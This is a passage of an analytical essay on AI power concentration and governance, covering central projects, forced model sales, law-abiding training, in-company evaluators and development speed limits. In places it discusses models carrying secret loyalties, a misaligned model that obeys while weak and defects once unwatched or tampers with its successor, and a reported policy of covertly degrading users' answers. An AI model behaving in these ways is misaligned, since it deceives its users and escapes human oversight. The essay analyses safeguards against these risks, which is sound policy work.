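But Forethought points out that either arrangement would go well only if the US government did its job well, so evidence that it can't regulate several companies is also evidence that it would run a single project badly.

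Some arrangements fall between a single central project and fully independent companies. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Either arrangement would create a point of leverage without giving one organisation control over every stage of development.

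### Selling every model that a company uses

Cotra doubts that anyone could reliably keep several companies level. She is interested in two other rules, which could help even if one company is ahead.

One proposal would require a company that uses a model internally to let anyone buy access to it. The company could no longer spend six months with an AI workforce that nobody else had, because the army, newspapers and its rivals could use the same AI.

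Cotra notes that an outside body would have to verify compliance, which means knowing which models the company was running. The law would also have to define "use", since companies train many experimental models that they barely touch. The rule would have to cover both price and quantity, because otherwise a company could put 99% of its chips into its own research, offer the remaining 1% at an absurd price, and still claim to comply. Forethought proposes a version with cheap access, but that wouldn't help customers much if the company had no chips to spare.

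Cotra's rule is harder to apply to dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted models that were very good at hacking. Under the rule, they would have to either sell such a model to everyone or stop using it. Selling it would help criminals, while giving it up would slow their research. Slower research might please people who fear misalignment, but it would help any foreign rival that didn't follow the rule. An exception for dangerous models would solve this, but it would exempt the models most useful for a coup.

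Forethought suggests a different limit, which would require the leader to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" of its best one. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. This rule would limit the capability gap rather than the lead in time. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a rival that bought the weights could be up to a year behind. If it grew tenfold a month, the rival could be only a month behind, so the limit would still work in a fast takeoff. But each new buyer would give spies another place to steal the weights.

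### Training AI to obey the law

Cotra's other rule is that models should obey the law instead of the company that made them. Such a model should refuse an executive's request to hack the army's drones. Internal controls should also make it hard to retrain the model in secret.

Outsiders would again have to check that the company had complied, which is harder than checking what it sells. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that talking to a model is not enough, so auditors would need access to the training data and a record of everyone who could change it. The rule also works only if training works, because a misaligned model might obey the law while it was weak and stop once it could get away with it.

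The law may also be a weak protection. Davidson and colleagues point out that secretly making an AI loyal to someone might not be illegal. A president whose party controls the legislature can change the law, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about uses the Pentagon considered lawful. The rule would move power from the company to whoever makes and interprets the law, so it protects well against a chief executive but much less well against a head of state.

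### Remedies from the coups report

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armies adopt two safeguards that don't depend on the law being good. Orders should go through several officers, so that no one person commands enough robots to stage a coup. Armies should also buy AI from several independent developers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems doesn't reach the rest. The second safeguard fails if all the suppliers used the same lab's AI to build their products, because that AI could have put the same loyalty into each of them.

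One proposal is to divide the work of training a model among several teams inside an AI company. One team would write the rules for the model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would run the training. An executive who wanted to insert a loyalty into the model would then have to corrupt or deceive several teams. Human teams would stay in charge of the different stages even after AI could do all the work. The company could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places so that anyone could later check whether the model had changed, though a match wouldn't prove that the model was safe to begin with.

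Davidson and colleagues would set different access rules for different AI abilities. They think a company should usually share AI that is good at political strategy widely, because a leader with sole access could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Defenders of important systems should get hacking abilities before the public does. Several government bodies should oversee AI that designs weapons. Employees and auditors should have access to the best research AI, so that nobody can use better AI to hide a loyalty from them. This approach handles dangerous models better than Cotra's rule for selling them, but someone has to decide which defenders to trust, and Anthropic made that decision itself for Mythos Preview.

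A powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson and colleagues answer that some would be hard to remove alone, since a government can't rewrite a contract without the company's agreement. They also expect many would-be coup leaders to be opportunists, who would act if they already had the means but wouldn't spend months dismantling safeguards. This seems right. They are less convincing when they suggest that even powerful people have reason to support safeguards because nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. By late 2026, the heads of a few companies and governments can see that they are among the people most likely to be in that position.

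### Open access

*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* argues that a handful of companies already decide who may do advanced AI research. Its main example is a policy under which Anthropic could make a model's answers worse, without telling the user, when the user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but the essay objects that the company had assumed it was entitled to make such a decision.

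The essay compares AI to the early internet, which stayed open because a few people designed it so that anyone could build on it. It also says medicine and aviation became safer because people outside any one company could find mistakes and challenge assumptions. It proposes a "research commons" funded by public and charitable money, with a lot of computing power and access to the best models, so that scientists could study those models without joining a private lab.

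The usual reply is that open access spreads dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. The aviation industry can learn from a crash because a crash kills hundreds of people at most. If an open model helped someone release an engineered virus, the mistake might be too large to learn from, and nobody could recall the model. Open-weight models limit how far a leader can get ahead of the public, but they also let criminals remove their safeguards.

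The essay partly accepts this, since it takes the danger of biological weapons seriously and rejects "openness at all costs". A commons could let thousands of researchers examine a model on secure computers without publishing its weights. Far more people could then check the model for hidden loyalties and bad goals than could misuse it. A commons would do less to stop one lab from winning because, as the essay acknowledges, it couldn't match the largest companies' budgets.

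### Evaluators inside the companies

In 2026, companies began to try a more limited form of outside access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outsiders deep access and lets them publish their conclusions. Evaluators must not own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's staff have Anthropic equipment and office space, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

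Anthropic adds that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has.

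Gyges wrote this in September, before the new arrangement began. In November, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which shows it is willing to contradict the company. But METR had to leave out most of its best evidence, and it can't stop a training run. Evaluators like these give the public and the government better information, but they don't give them control.

That could still help against a coup. An executive who wanted to give a model a secret loyalty would have to hide the work from evaluators who see the company's internal systems every day. The company could remove them first, but doing so without a good explanation would itself be a warning sign. The evaluators could also notice a misaligned AI behaving strangely, if they had enough time and staff to look.

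### Slowing everyone down

One of Cotra's readers asked whether it would be better to stop AI from matching human researchers, which would avoid many of these choices. No leading company has accepted this idea, but several now support developing AI more slowly.

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case people need one, but it doesn't ask for the slowdown itself.

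In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for alignment. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong.

In November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As Stanton explains, it would require risk assessments and embedded evaluators, and would let the government stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or from using or training it internally. A developer would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that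 Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic will wait 14 days. Anthropic has also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate the start of an intelligence explosion from its most dangerous stage, waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total.

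Even that may be too generous, because research doesn't stop during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays weren't longer because developers kept working with their previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. A few months could be valuable, but that is far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

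A wait could have a larger effect on who leads. If a company is three months ahead of its rival and it alone waits 60 days, it can start doing research with a model of a given strength only about one month before the rival. A 90-day wait would remove the head start, while a 14-day wait would remove about a sixth of it. This may be why Anthropic chose a short wait for itself and wants the law to impose a longer one on everyone.

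The same problem exists between countries. If only American companies obeyed a 60-day rule and Chinese progress didn't slow, a delay of 126 days would use up more than half of the average American lead of seven months. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to learn from. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter export controls, better security and measures against distillation.

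The law also faces domestic opposition. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one expert told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

### Whether companies may agree to slow down

Without a law, the companies could try to agree among themselves. On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs point to 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began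 earlier.

According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer fears leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between the most powerful technology companies.

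Public support for an idea is weak evidence of a secret deal, especially since Amodei's essay said that some coordination would need the government's help. But the lawyer's concern is reasonable. Companies that jointly decide how fast to develop AI, and perhaps who may join them, could have much of the power of a single leader while looking like competitors. A public agreement that outsiders can inspect would be less dangerous than a secret one.

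Amodei asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them, and wrote that the government wouldn't have to take part. Permission to talk might be enough for companies to share safety methods. A joint speed limit probably needs a law, because a company that breaks a voluntary one gains an advantage over those that follow it.

### Which measures help against both dangers

The table shows whom each measure would give more power and how it would affect the two dangers.

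| Measure | Who gains power | Misuse by people | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Western project | The project and its government | Coups become easier, but terrorists may find models harder to steal | A longer lead could allow a pause |
| Selling every model used internally | Customers and rival companies | Coups become harder and crime easier | More people can test the model, but rivals stay closer |
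| Publishing model weights | Anyone with enough chips | Coups become harder and crime easier | More people can study the model, but nobody can recall it |
| Training AI to obey the law | Lawmakers and courts | Helps more against executives than presidents | Helps if the training works |
| Several suppliers for the army | Several companies | One hidden loyalty can't control every system | Helps unless the systems share a fault |
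| Control over training, with audits | Auditors and staff | Loyalties become harder to insert | Helps catch an AI that tampers with its successor |
| Evaluators inside companies | Evaluators and the people they inform | Plots become harder to hide | Bad behaviour becomes easier to notice |
| A wait or speed limit for everyone | Whoever enforces it | More time to prepare defences | More time for alignment |

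Merging projects, forcing sales and publishing weights all change how many people have the best AI, and each reduces one danger and increases another. Which policy people prefer depends on whether they most fear a president, a terrorist or a rogue AI. People with different fears should find it easier to agree on audits, control over training and evaluators, because these make it harder for either a person or an AI to act in secret. Using several suppliers and training AI to obey the law can also help against dangers from both people and AI, but less reliably.

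A speed limit also helps against both, but it gives its enforcer a lot of power. A president who could block training runs could block those of the one company whose AI refused illegal orders. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that countries share some decisions about AI, as the United States, Britain and Canada did for nuclear weapons through a joint committee during the Second World War. Such a committee would decide more slowly than a president, but that would matter less if the speed limit had already slowed the takeoff.
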